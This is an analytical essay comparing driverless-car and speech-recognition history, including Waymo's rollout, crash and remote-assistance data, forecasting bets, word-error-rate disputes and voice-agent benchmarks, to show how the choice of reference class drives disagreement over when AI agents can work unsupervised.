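Driverless cars are a closer precedent than batteries for unsupervised AI agents, because their record includes failures as well as prices. Driverless car companies also had to decide when to remove the human checker, as a firm using an AI agent for invoices must. But people draw very different waiting times from this history because they measure to different events.

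### From the autobahn to fifteen cities

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns reported that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on the autobahn outside Munich. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing the announcement. The American military research agency DARPA later held three races for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the 2004 desert course, but five finished the 2005 one. In the 2007 race, the vehicles drove through a mock town among other robot cars and human drivers.

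Google started a driverless car project in 2009 and later turned it into a company, Waymo. In October 2020, Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Five years later it served only five cities, but expansion then sped up. In March 2026 it was operating in ten cities and providing nearly 500,000 rides a week, according to the description of a podcast with its co-chief executive, Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026). By September it was in 14 cities according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and 15 according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

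Stumpf puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Between late 2025 and late 2026, Waymo roughly tripled its number of cities but only doubled its fleet, because the new cities have few cars. Counting cities therefore makes its growth look faster than it was. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver. The first three, which are older service areas, have about 70% of the fleet.

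### Forecasts made along the way

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, made the best-known optimistic forecasts. Brooks lists several of them, along with forecasts by Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project. In a later post, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also scores his own January 2018 forecasts. The table shows how a selection of these forecasts turned out, judged by the event each forecaster named.

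| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2015 | Teslas have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Missed |
| Musk | 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Missed |
| Musk | 2019 | A million Teslas that need no attention in 2020 | Missed |
| Urmson | 2019 | Small driverless services within five years | Met in 2020 |
| Urmson | 2019 | Tens of thousands of driverless cars within five years | Missed |
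| Brooks | 2018 | A restricted driverless taxi service in a big US city, no earlier than 2021 | Close, or correct if remote help disqualifies a service |
| Brooks | 2018 | Such services in ten big US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Correct |
| Brooks | 2018 | A taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, no earlier than 2032 | Too late by about eight years, unless remote help disqualifies it |
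| Brooks | 2019 | No driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 | Correct |

Carmakers made poor forecasts too. Ford, for example, said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. Brooks collected 20 forecasts that industry executives made around 2017. By his count, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

Brooks, the sceptic, has the better record, partly because of how he framed his forecasts. Most of them say "no earlier than" a certain year, so slow progress could never prove them wrong. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028 or 2060. He gave latest dates for only a few events. For example, he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but in a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he says this expectation is in grave danger.

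The event being forecast also changed. In 2018 most people took "self-driving car" to mean a car that a family could own. According to the law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), "automated vehicle" now almost means "robotaxi", and Waymo deploys its vehicles only in fleets. Musk's early forecasts were about private cars, so Waymo's success would not have made them true even if it had come sooner.

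### Bets with recorded terms

Bets are easier to score than public statements because both sides have to agree on the event beforehand. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. Christiano put the probability at 60% and made about a dozen such bets, mostly because nearly everyone disagreed, including people working on driverless cars. A forecaster who sampled those workers would have predicted a much later date than one who sampled executives' public statements.

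Christiano lost, and in 2023 he thought that 30% to 40% would have been a reasonable probability in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He also made a new forecast, with a median of two and a half years, or about the start of 2026, for when the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the fifty largest American cities. Waymo was serving ten cities by March 2026, but one of them, Orlando, is outside the largest fifty. By August it had added Nashville, which brought the number within the largest fifty to ten. If all these services count as open to the public, the second forecast was at most a few months too early.

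In 2010, the journalist Timothy B. Lee took the pessimistic side of a $500 bet with Ryan Avent about driverless cars. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent wins if, on his daughter's sixteenth birthday in 2026, someone without a licence can get into a car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrives. The car must be legal and generally available, and nobody may help guide it, either from inside or "over the air".

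Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports winning the bet with Avent, which came due in March 2026. Waymo was giving nearly 500,000 rides a week that month. Avent would have lost even if Waymo had served the route in the bet, because Waymo's cars get remote help. But Lee's broader claim in 2010, that self-driving cars would probably not be available to consumers before the 2030s, was wrong if robotaxis count.

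In another bet, which is still open, Jeff Atwood wagered $10,000 against fellow programmer John Carmack that fully autonomous cars would not be commercially available in major cities by January 1, 2030 (*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*). To count, a car must handle every driving task in all conditions short of disasters and emergencies, so Atwood could still win even if Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars.

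### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

The human benchmark starts from police crash reports and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes. They also raise the count of injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to police, but make no such correction for serious injuries.

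This benchmark is a reference class, and choosing another one changes the result. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark but only 1.95 in the Phoenix one. Waymo's overall rate is 0.67, so the reduction would be 66% instead of 82% if the Phoenix benchmark were used alone. It would be about 74% if the local benchmarks were kept but not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's crash rate is well below the human rate in both cases.

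Other limits are harder to quantify. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person. The benchmark also excludes freeways, and the cities covered get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped. Quartz also cites critics who want more outside evaluations, because Waymo produced or helped produce much of the evidence.

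Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and the company publishes the data behind its calculations, so other researchers can repeat them. Journals have reviewed the method. The insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers, but it did so together with Waymo. In a June post by Waymo (2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. These outside checks make an arithmetic error unlikely, but they depend on Waymo reporting its crashes fully.

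### How many miles are enough

Waymo's first published comparison covered 7.1 million miles, up to late 2023. By June 2026 the total was 38 times as large, so it had doubled about every six months. Growth has since slowed, and at the latest quarter's pace the next doubling would take about ten months.

The extra miles made it possible to study rarer events. On today's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 27 injury crashes in 7.1 million miles, enough to detect a large difference. But they would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes, so even zero would have been weak evidence of a difference. By June 2026 the expected number of serious-injury crashes had risen to about 58, and Waymo had three. Allowing for chance, this is consistent with a reduction of 85% to 99%.

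Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles without a death would show parity with human drivers, and Waymo's total mileage is close to that. At the national death rate they used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Showing a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles by their calculation. Waymo would need another fifty years to reach that at its current four million miles a week, or about ten years with five times as many cars. If the true improvement is closer to 95%, a few hundred million miles would probably be enough, because larger differences take fewer miles to detect.

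The same page allows a rough check on the experience curve. After 71.1 million miles, Waymo cars had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag. By 271.3 million miles the number was about 80, so the average rate had fallen from 0.48 to 0.29 per million miles. That gives an exponent *b* of about 0.37, which is within NIST's typical range. At that pace, adding another nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold drop in the crash rate, would take roughly 500 times as many miles.

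Two points can't establish a curve, especially when the mix of cities changed between them. The crash rate may have a floor, since even a careful car can't always stop another driver from hitting it. Front-to-rear crashes make up more than two-fifths of the airbag crashes, and their rate is only 41% below the human benchmark, compared with 95% for crashes at intersections.

### Failures that crash rates miss

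A driverless car can fail without hitting anything, for example by stopping in the middle of a junction or needing a person to tell it what to do. Brooks describes three groups who help Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers do tasks on site, such as closing a door a passenger left open.

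Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the state's utilities regulator to report that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides. The table lists this alongside other kinds of failure.

| Failure | Where and when | Average miles between failures |
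|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote assistance | California, third quarter of 2026 | 200 |
| Contact of any kind, however minor | California, third quarter of 2026 | 170,000 |
| Crash with a reported injury | All areas, through June 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | All areas, through June 2026 | 90 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 450,000, or more than five nines. Someone who says driverless cars are already far more reliable than people and someone who says they still can't drive by themselves may both be using accurate figures.

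These figures are also relevant to the bet between Lee and Avent. If cars needed remote help as often on the roughly 140 miles between Washington and Philadelphia as they did in California, they would complete the trip without any help about half the time. The rate was 4.9 stops per thousand miles in both the second and third quarters, so it was not improving. Brooks wrote in January that cars were believed to need help every few miles, which is far more often, but he may have been counting help that doesn't involve a stop.

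Remote help can also fail for many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars are designed to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at the same time that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. An average over ordinary days would not have revealed this risk. Waymo then changed the software so that its cars would act more decisively in a power cut.

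Several faults led Waymo to issue recalls, which it usually carries out by updating the cars' software. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had their warning lights flashing. Waymo had already changed the software in November, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that a school district in Austin counted five more incidents after the change. In May 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 cars over their handling of flooded roads.

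Waymo's cars had repeated trouble with freeway construction zones. The company stopped using freeways in May and began to return at the end of July. Between those dates, it said in a recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) that its cars might enter construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zones or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

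Two more recalls followed within days. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both covered all 4,488 vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand. The flood failures were a new kind, as one would expect with a long tail of rare situations. Failures involving school buses and construction zones recurred after an attempted fix, which is more like the floor described earlier. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, so it would not have appeared in the crash rates.

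Robotaxis have also obstructed emergency services. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) lists this among the reasons authorities ordered some off the streets, along with traffic jams and injuries to bystanders. If a stationary robotaxi delays a fire engine, someone may die as a result, and the robotaxi's crash record would not include that death.

### The firms that stopped, and Tesla's route

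So far this history has mostly been about Waymo, the firm that succeeded. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022. According to Brooks, Cruise, owned by General Motors, was running a public service in San Francisco before Waymo was. In 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was not fully open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service that year and shut it down in December 2024.

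A forecaster who measures only how long Waymo took leaves out the firms that failed, which is the same mistake as leaving out the curriculum teams that gave up. For a firm that set out to build a robotaxi in the 2010s, the most likely outcome may have been no lasting service. Which firm succeeds matters much less to a city resident, so the time to the first success is a better guide for them.

Tesla has tried another route to driverless cars. It sells cars that drive themselves while the owner supervises, and plans to improve them until they need no supervision. Its cars rely on cameras alone, whereas Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate*, from the investment research firm Contrary Research, describes Tesla's approach as a bet that enough data and computing power can replace the more expensive sensors. Dolgov, Waymo's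 co-chief executive, argues that cars which need supervision will never simply evolve into robotaxis.

Dolgov has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Tesla's record so far supports it. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Musk said the fleet would grow to 500, but by November the plan was only to double the existing fleet. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis still had a person either inside or following in another car. If Tesla removes these people, its history so far would be a poor guide to its growth, because its fleet could expand much faster than Waymo's by using cars Tesla has already sold.

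### How long it took

Here is how the wait from 2009 depends on the end event:

| End event | First reached | Wait from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on public roads with a person ready to take over | By 2010 | About 1 year |
| Rides for selected members of the public, with a safety driver | 2017 | 8 years |
| Public rides with nobody at the wheel, in part of one urban area | October 2020 | Nearly 12 years |
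| The same in ten cities | Early 2026 | 17 years |
| A service that needs no remote help | Not yet | Nearly 18 years so far |
| Driving wherever and whenever a person could | Not yet | Nearly 18 years so far |
| A profitable service | Not by March 2026 | More than 17 years |

The last row relies on a Fortune headline from that month, which calls Waymo one of two Google projects that aren't making any money.

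The last three rows are censored, meaning the outcome had not happened when observation ended, so we know only a minimum waiting time. Recording these waits as exactly 18 years would understate them, and dropping them would leave only the events that came early.

The start date is also open to choice. Public driverless rides came 33 years after Dickmanns's announcement, 15 years after the first successful DARPA race and nearly 12 years after Google began its self-driving project. To compare cars with AI agents, a forecaster has to decide which of these moments best matches where agents are today.

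*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) shows how much later a forecast can be when the end event is strict. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, doesn't count Waymo's paid rides as a full commercial service because they depend on remote staff and narrow operating limits. At the end of 2024, Perrone estimated that a robotaxi service with little or no remote help was still about 15 years away. That puts it around 2039, thirty years after Google started its self-driving project.

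The estimate depends on a model that is very sensitive to its inputs. With the exponent of 0.4 that Perrone uses, raising the assumed number of deaths per fatal crash from one to five multiplies the required testing by 56. Under the model, driverless trucks would therefore need more than 225 years of reliability testing, compared with about ten for private cars. Perrone admits that such results may mean the model is too conservative. The paper's definition of a full service is more useful, because it explains how someone could see a Waymo on the road and still say that robotaxis were 15 years away.

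### What caused the delay

Lee's 2010 post gave several reasons to expect a long wait, and most of them turned out to matter. Lee thought driving on typical roads in normal conditions was already practically a solved problem, and the difficulty was everything else. Brooks gives an example from November 2025, when a delivery truck with a long load sticking out was parked outside his house on a steep street in San Francisco. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked towards it to make it back up. A human driver would have seen the problem and turned round.

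Proving safety took a long time as well, but it doesn't seem to have delayed the launch. Waymo opened to the public in 2020, when it had driven far too few miles to compare its rate of serious injuries with that of human drivers. It relied on a "safety case", a structured argument from tests and analysis that the risk was acceptable. The statistical evidence came years later, from running the service. An office agent's developers could launch this way only if someone accepted the risk before the statistical evidence existed.

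Lee expected regulators to be so timid that approval alone would take until after 2026, and argued that the legal debate would start only once the technology worked. But Arizona let Waymo operate early, and California's harshest decisions followed actual failures. This makes the effect of regulation hard to separate from that of rare situations, because a car that handled construction zones properly would not have lost access to freeways. Approval did hold back some expansion. California's regulator approved service in San Diego in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened there at the start of September.

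Hardware and cost affected the size of the fleet more than the date of the first ride. For years Waymo fitted its equipment to Jaguar cars. Its newer vehicle, the Ojai, is meant to be cheaper, but ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) counted only about 300 in service in August. The cars also have to bring in enough revenue to justify running them. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second, and a car without a passenger may still need remote help.

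Each new city adds work. Before opening in Germany, Waymo plans to map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). But Waymo has become much quicker at adding cities. It took about five years to get from its first city to its fifth, less than a year to reach its tenth, and around six months to reach its fifteenth. This fits what Patel told Karpathy about new cities.

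Some setbacks had little to do with the technology. Christiano mentions the pandemic, which hurt ride-hailing just as the first public service was opening. The causes of delay also overlapped, so the time lost to each can't simply be added up. A software agent needs no lidar or street maps, so a forecaster might reasonably subtract the time those took, but nobody has measured how many of the twelve years that would remove.

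## Speech recognition and voice assistants: wide use before full reliability

Speech recognition spread while even the best systems still got several words in a hundred wrong, whereas Waymo could not remove the driver from its cars until they very rarely crashed. People who cite speech recognition as a precedent expect AI agents to spread in the same way.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate. They compare the system's transcript with a correct one and count the wrong words (*S*), the missing words (*D*) and the extra words (*I*). They then divide by the number of words the person actually said (*N*):

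word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose someone says "set a timer for fifteen minutes" and the system transcribes it as "set timer for fifty minutes please". One word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra. That makes three errors for six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%.

The measure counts every word equally, although some matter far more than others. If "fifty" were the only mistake, the timer would be wrong with an error rate of 17%, whereas a system that only dropped "a" and added "please" would set the right timer despite an error rate of 33%.

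Even when the word error rate is low, many sentences can also contain at least one error. At a 5% rate, with independent errors, a ten-word request is transcribed perfectly only about 60% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, so the true share of perfect transcriptions is probably higher.

### Human parity on Switchboard

In the 1990s researchers began collecting Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. It became the best-known test of conversational speech, which is harder to transcribe than a newspaper read aloud. A related test, CallHome, uses calls between friends and family, who speak more casually.

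Error rates on Switchboard fell from 14% to about 6% within a few years in the 2010s, as neural networks improved. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, but the Microsoft team could trace it only to a "personal communication". To get a better figure, they added the test recordings, without comment, to a transcription firm's weekly workload.

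IBM researchers doubted the result and hired their own transcribers. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, reported much lower human error rates, especially on CallHome:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
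| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

IBM's system made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers on both tests, but more than IBM's best transcriber, including about 50% more on CallHome. Microsoft had measured ordinary commercial work with one round of correction, while IBM's transcribers listened to each recording several times before a senior colleague checked the result. Whether the system had reached "human level" therefore depended on which transcribers the researchers chose, much as Waymo's safety record depends on which drivers it is compared with.

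The Switchboard test also favoured the machines because, as Saon and colleagues point out, 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data.

### Error rates in 2026

Today's systems make almost no mistakes on easy recordings. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found error rates often close to zero for mainstream American accents.

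Harder recordings still cause errors. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 systems by March 2026. The best average error rate was 5.4% on short English clips and 7.3% on long English recordings. The short clips come from audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and the European Parliament, among other sources. The 5.4% rate is almost the same as IBM's in 2017, but the recordings are different, so this doesn't mean that progress stopped.

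Even these figures may be too favourable. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), Ayllon, Baird and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume silenced names and numbers in test recordings and checked whether systems wrote the missing words anyway. They also checked whether systems reproduced known mistakes in the official transcripts. Most of the 11 leaderboard systems they examined showed signs of having been fitted to the test.

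### What the parity tests left out

Accents cause some of the largest differences in error rates. For each of eight sets of recordings, Metzger and colleagues compared a standard accent with the accent that systems handled worst. The average gap across 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. In one set, even the system that did best on Vietnamese English had an error rate 10 points higher for that accent than for mainstream American speech.

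The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be at least about 0.5 to count as significant, so slow progress in the other six sets could have gone unnoticed. But progress was not steady. The error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points from one system to the next.

Part of the reason is that developers rarely test how well their systems handle accents. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the technical reports for these systems, and only 12 addressed accents at all. A company that tests each new model on mainstream American English will notice if accuracy drops for those speakers, but it may not notice a decline for anyone else.

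Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all made more errors for Black speakers than for white ones. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes this mainly to training data, which came disproportionately from white speakers of standard American English. It also cites work showing that systems miss the habitual "be" of African American English. "She be working" means that she usually works, so dropping "be" changes the meaning.

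Larger models have not solved the problem. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech, yet studies in 2024 found uneven results for speakers of African American English. A forecaster who extrapolates the average error rate could therefore misjudge by years when the system will work for a particular group, even if the forecast of the average is correct.

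Names are also difficult because the sound alone often doesn't identify them. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) cites an experiment in which a system correctly recognised only 2.4% of the names in a user's contacts. Giving it the contact list raised this to 73.5%. More recordings of other people would have helped much less, so this is an example of the failure floors described earlier. The developers lowered it by supplying the missing information.

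Noise and overlapping speech were also mostly absent from the parity tests, where each side of the call had its own channel. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven widely used systems on real speech in four languages. They found that performance fell severely in difficult conditions, and that a system that handled one condition or language well didn't necessarily handle another. When the sound was poor, systems often invented plausible words that nobody had said. These errors are more dangerous than garbled text because a reader is less likely to spot them.

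### From a transcript to a completed request

A transcription program only has to write down the words, but a voice assistant must also work out what the person wants, choose an action and carry it out. If someone says "move my three o'clock with Dana to Thursday", the assistant has to find the right meeting, check Thursday's calendar and make the change. Suppose that recognizing the words, understanding the request, choosing the action and carrying it out each succeed 95% of the time, independently. The assistant would then complete about 81% of requests, and perfect speech recognition would raise this only to about 86%.

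In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) measured how often voice agents complete customer-service requests. They adapted 278 tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight, from the successor to τ-bench and had a simulated customer speak to each agent by phone. A task counted as complete only if the company's database ended up in the right state and the agent had given the customer the required information.

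A text agent running GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Three voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech. With varied accents, background noise and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%.

The best voice agent, xAI's, scored 34 points below the text agent on clear speech and lost another 13 points in realistic conditions. Almost three-quarters of its shortfall was therefore present before noise and accents were added. Some of that could be mishearing, since callers had to give names and email addresses over a telephone-quality line. But the text agent could also reason for as long as it needed before answering, while the voice agents had to answer in real time. Text models that didn't reason first did only slightly better than the voice agents on clear speech.

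Newer voice models may do better, but a firm that chose a voice agent by its word error rate would have learned little about how many customers the agent could help. The effect of accents also varied widely between companies. xAI's agent lost 38% of its clear-speech performance, while Google's was nearly unaffected.

### Siri and Alexa before language models

Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Amazon followed with Alexa in 2014. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) calls Siri's arrival arguably the field's most significant milestone so far, because it made speech technology mainstream. By 2021, according to Hannun, many people used speech every day to search, send messages and talk to assistants, which few had done before 2010.

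The assistants spread much faster than they improved. *Talking with Robots* (2019) describes a large gap between the formulaic exchanges that spoken systems could manage and the flexibility of human conversation. People learned which requests worked and mostly kept to those. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), the German columnist Martin Thalberg lists lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio as the things that made the old Alexa useful, and suspects that many others bought it for the same purposes. This is one user's account, but it fits the usual description of how people used these devices.

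### The rebuilt assistants

Both companies have since rebuilt their assistants around large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon announced its version, Alexa+, in February 2025. By October 2026 it was free to all Amazon Prime members and worked on Echo speakers, tablets, phones and the web, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). It reached Japan only on October 29, as an early-access version, according to *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (ケータイ Watch, 2026).

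Apple took longer. It promised a more capable Siri in June 2024, postponed it in March 2025 and released it on September 14, 2026, with its iPhone software, iOS 27. Some users may have had to wait longer. In August, AppleInsider's *You'll have to wait in line for Siri AI in iOS 27* (2026) reported that Apple was preparing a wait list.

Reviews give only a rough idea of how reliable the new assistants are. *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* (Christoffel, 2026) describes Siri enthusiastically after a month with a test version, while *iOS 27 preview* (Smith, 2026) calls it "practical but plain". Thalberg switched Alexa+ off after a week, complaining that Amazon had made Alexa smarter but spoiled what used to work. None of the three reviewers measured how often requests succeeded.

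Thalberg's complaint points to a risk that matters for forecasts about agents. The old Alexa matched requests to a limited set of commands, which made it inflexible but fairly predictable. A language model can handle many more requests and still be less reliable at old tasks, such as setting a timer. A single success rate could then go up or down depending on which requests people make.

### What speech researchers expected

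Roger K. Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, has surveyed people at a leading speech recognition workshop every six years since 1997. Moore asks them to give the year when each event on a list will happen, or to answer "never". The first results were so pessimistic that the organisers, worried about the effect on funding agencies, decided not to publish them.

Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, compare the first five surveys. The table gives the median answer for some of the events:

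| Event | 1997 survey | 2003 survey | 2009 survey | 2015 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by phone with an automatic system | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Systems are as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A machine can pass for a person in a phone chat of over ten minutes | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
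| All twelve original events | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |

The overall median date moved 18 years later in the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, but only two years later in the next 12. The share of "never" answers rose from 17% in 1997 to 28% in 2009, then fell to 2% in 2021. The 2021 survey had only 21 respondents, compared with 127 in 2009, so the recent optimism may partly reflect who chose to answer.

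In 1997 the respondents expected voice recognition to be common at home within ten years, but it took about 25. Flight booking by voice was delayed even longer, partly because people started booking online. A forecaster who attributes that whole delay to failures of speech recognition would overstate how long such technology takes.

The same community was too pessimistic about methods. In 2003, 41% said that most systems would never abandon hidden Markov models, then the standard statistical technique for modelling speech sounds, and the median predicted date for abandoning them was 2040. By March 2026, the open-source systems on the leaderboard all used newer neural-network designs, and about a dozen had a large language model built in. The researchers expected steady progress with familiar methods, but adoption was slower than forecast and was followed by a change of method that many had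 ruled out.

The survey also found that, five years after Microsoft announced parity, the median respondent still did not expect systems to match an average transcriber until 2030.

### Why people used it so early

Speech recognition could spread despite a high error rate because most of its mistakes were easy to see and quick to fix. Suppose a message takes 30 seconds to type or 10 seconds to dictate, and 40% of dictated messages need a correction that takes another 10 seconds. Dictation then takes 14 seconds on average, less than half as long as typing. The speaker already knows what the text should say and can check it at a glance.

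Dictation therefore counts as use with a person checking, the second of the five end events described earlier. Its spread is good evidence that agents can find many users while they still make mistakes, if their work is quick to check. It is much weaker evidence about when people will stop checking. Setting timers by voice is closer to unsupervised use, but a wrong timer usually does little harm, so the break-even failure rate is high.

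An invoice agent doesn't share these advantages. A clerk who sees a wrong amount in the accounts can't tell it's wrong without opening the invoice, and by then the firm may have paid. An agent that drafts email replies would be a better match for speech recognition, since the person sending the reply reads it anyway. The history of speech recognition suggests that the use of AI to draft emails will spread years before its use to pay invoices, even if the same model does both.

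Hannun expected something similar for commercial transcription, predicting that by 2030 software would do 99% of the work while people checked its quality and handled the difficult recordings. Firms could then use software for nearly everything without trusting it completely.

### Did language models end the plateau?

The history so far suggests that assistants stay limited to simple tasks for a long time. But someone who expects fast progress could argue that assistants stalled because the old methods couldn't understand language, and that the remaining problems were solved quickly once language models could. If so, the long wait for language models is weak evidence about AI agents, which already use them.

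Hannun's forecast supports this reading. In August 2021 Hannun argued that language understanding, no longer speech recognition, was holding assistants back, and expected it to improve only incrementally by 2030. OpenAI released ChatGPT 15 months after that forecast. By then, the date in Moore's surveys for a convincing phone conversation had also fallen from 2050 to 2030, while the dates for more modest goals, such as voice control in cars, kept getting later.

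But a reliable assistant has to do more than understand language. Apple took almost four years after ChatGPT's release to ship its rebuilt Siri. GPT-5 still failed 15% of the customer-service tasks in text, short of even one nine of reliability (90%), and the best voice agent failed 62% in realistic conditions. Language models greatly widened what people could ask for, but there is much less evidence that they made assistants dependable enough to act without supervision.

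The two readings give very different dates because they measure from different starting points. The rebuilt Siri came almost 15 years after the original and less than four years after ChatGPT. A forecaster who thinks today's agents resemble the Siri of 2011, useful but in need of a new method, would add 15 years and expect a comparable advance around 2041. One who thinks they resemble ChatGPT in late 2022, with the method in place but the product still to be built, would add less than four years and expect it in 2030. Both dates are for the release of a much more capable product, and deployable reliability could come later.

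## How the choice of reference class drives disagreement about AI timelines

Forecasts for AI as a whole differ more than the two readings of Siri's history do. In November 2026, one group thought AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, while a researcher at Google DeepMind gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Part of the gap arises because some people compare AI with driverless cars, some with its own recent progress, and others with older technologies such as electricity.

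### AI agents as driverless cars

The comparison with driverless cars has four steps:

1. Driverless cars gave good demonstrations many years before the public could use them widely.
2. The delay came mostly from situations that the demonstrations didn't include.
3. AI agents now give good demonstrations, and real work will confront them with just as many unfamiliar situations.
4. Broad use of agents is therefore a decade or more away.

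In January 2025, Timothy B. Lee wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018. Lee had bet in 2010 that driverless cars would take a long time, but by May 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans, he thought large-scale commercial use was close. In October 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was about 4,000 cars.

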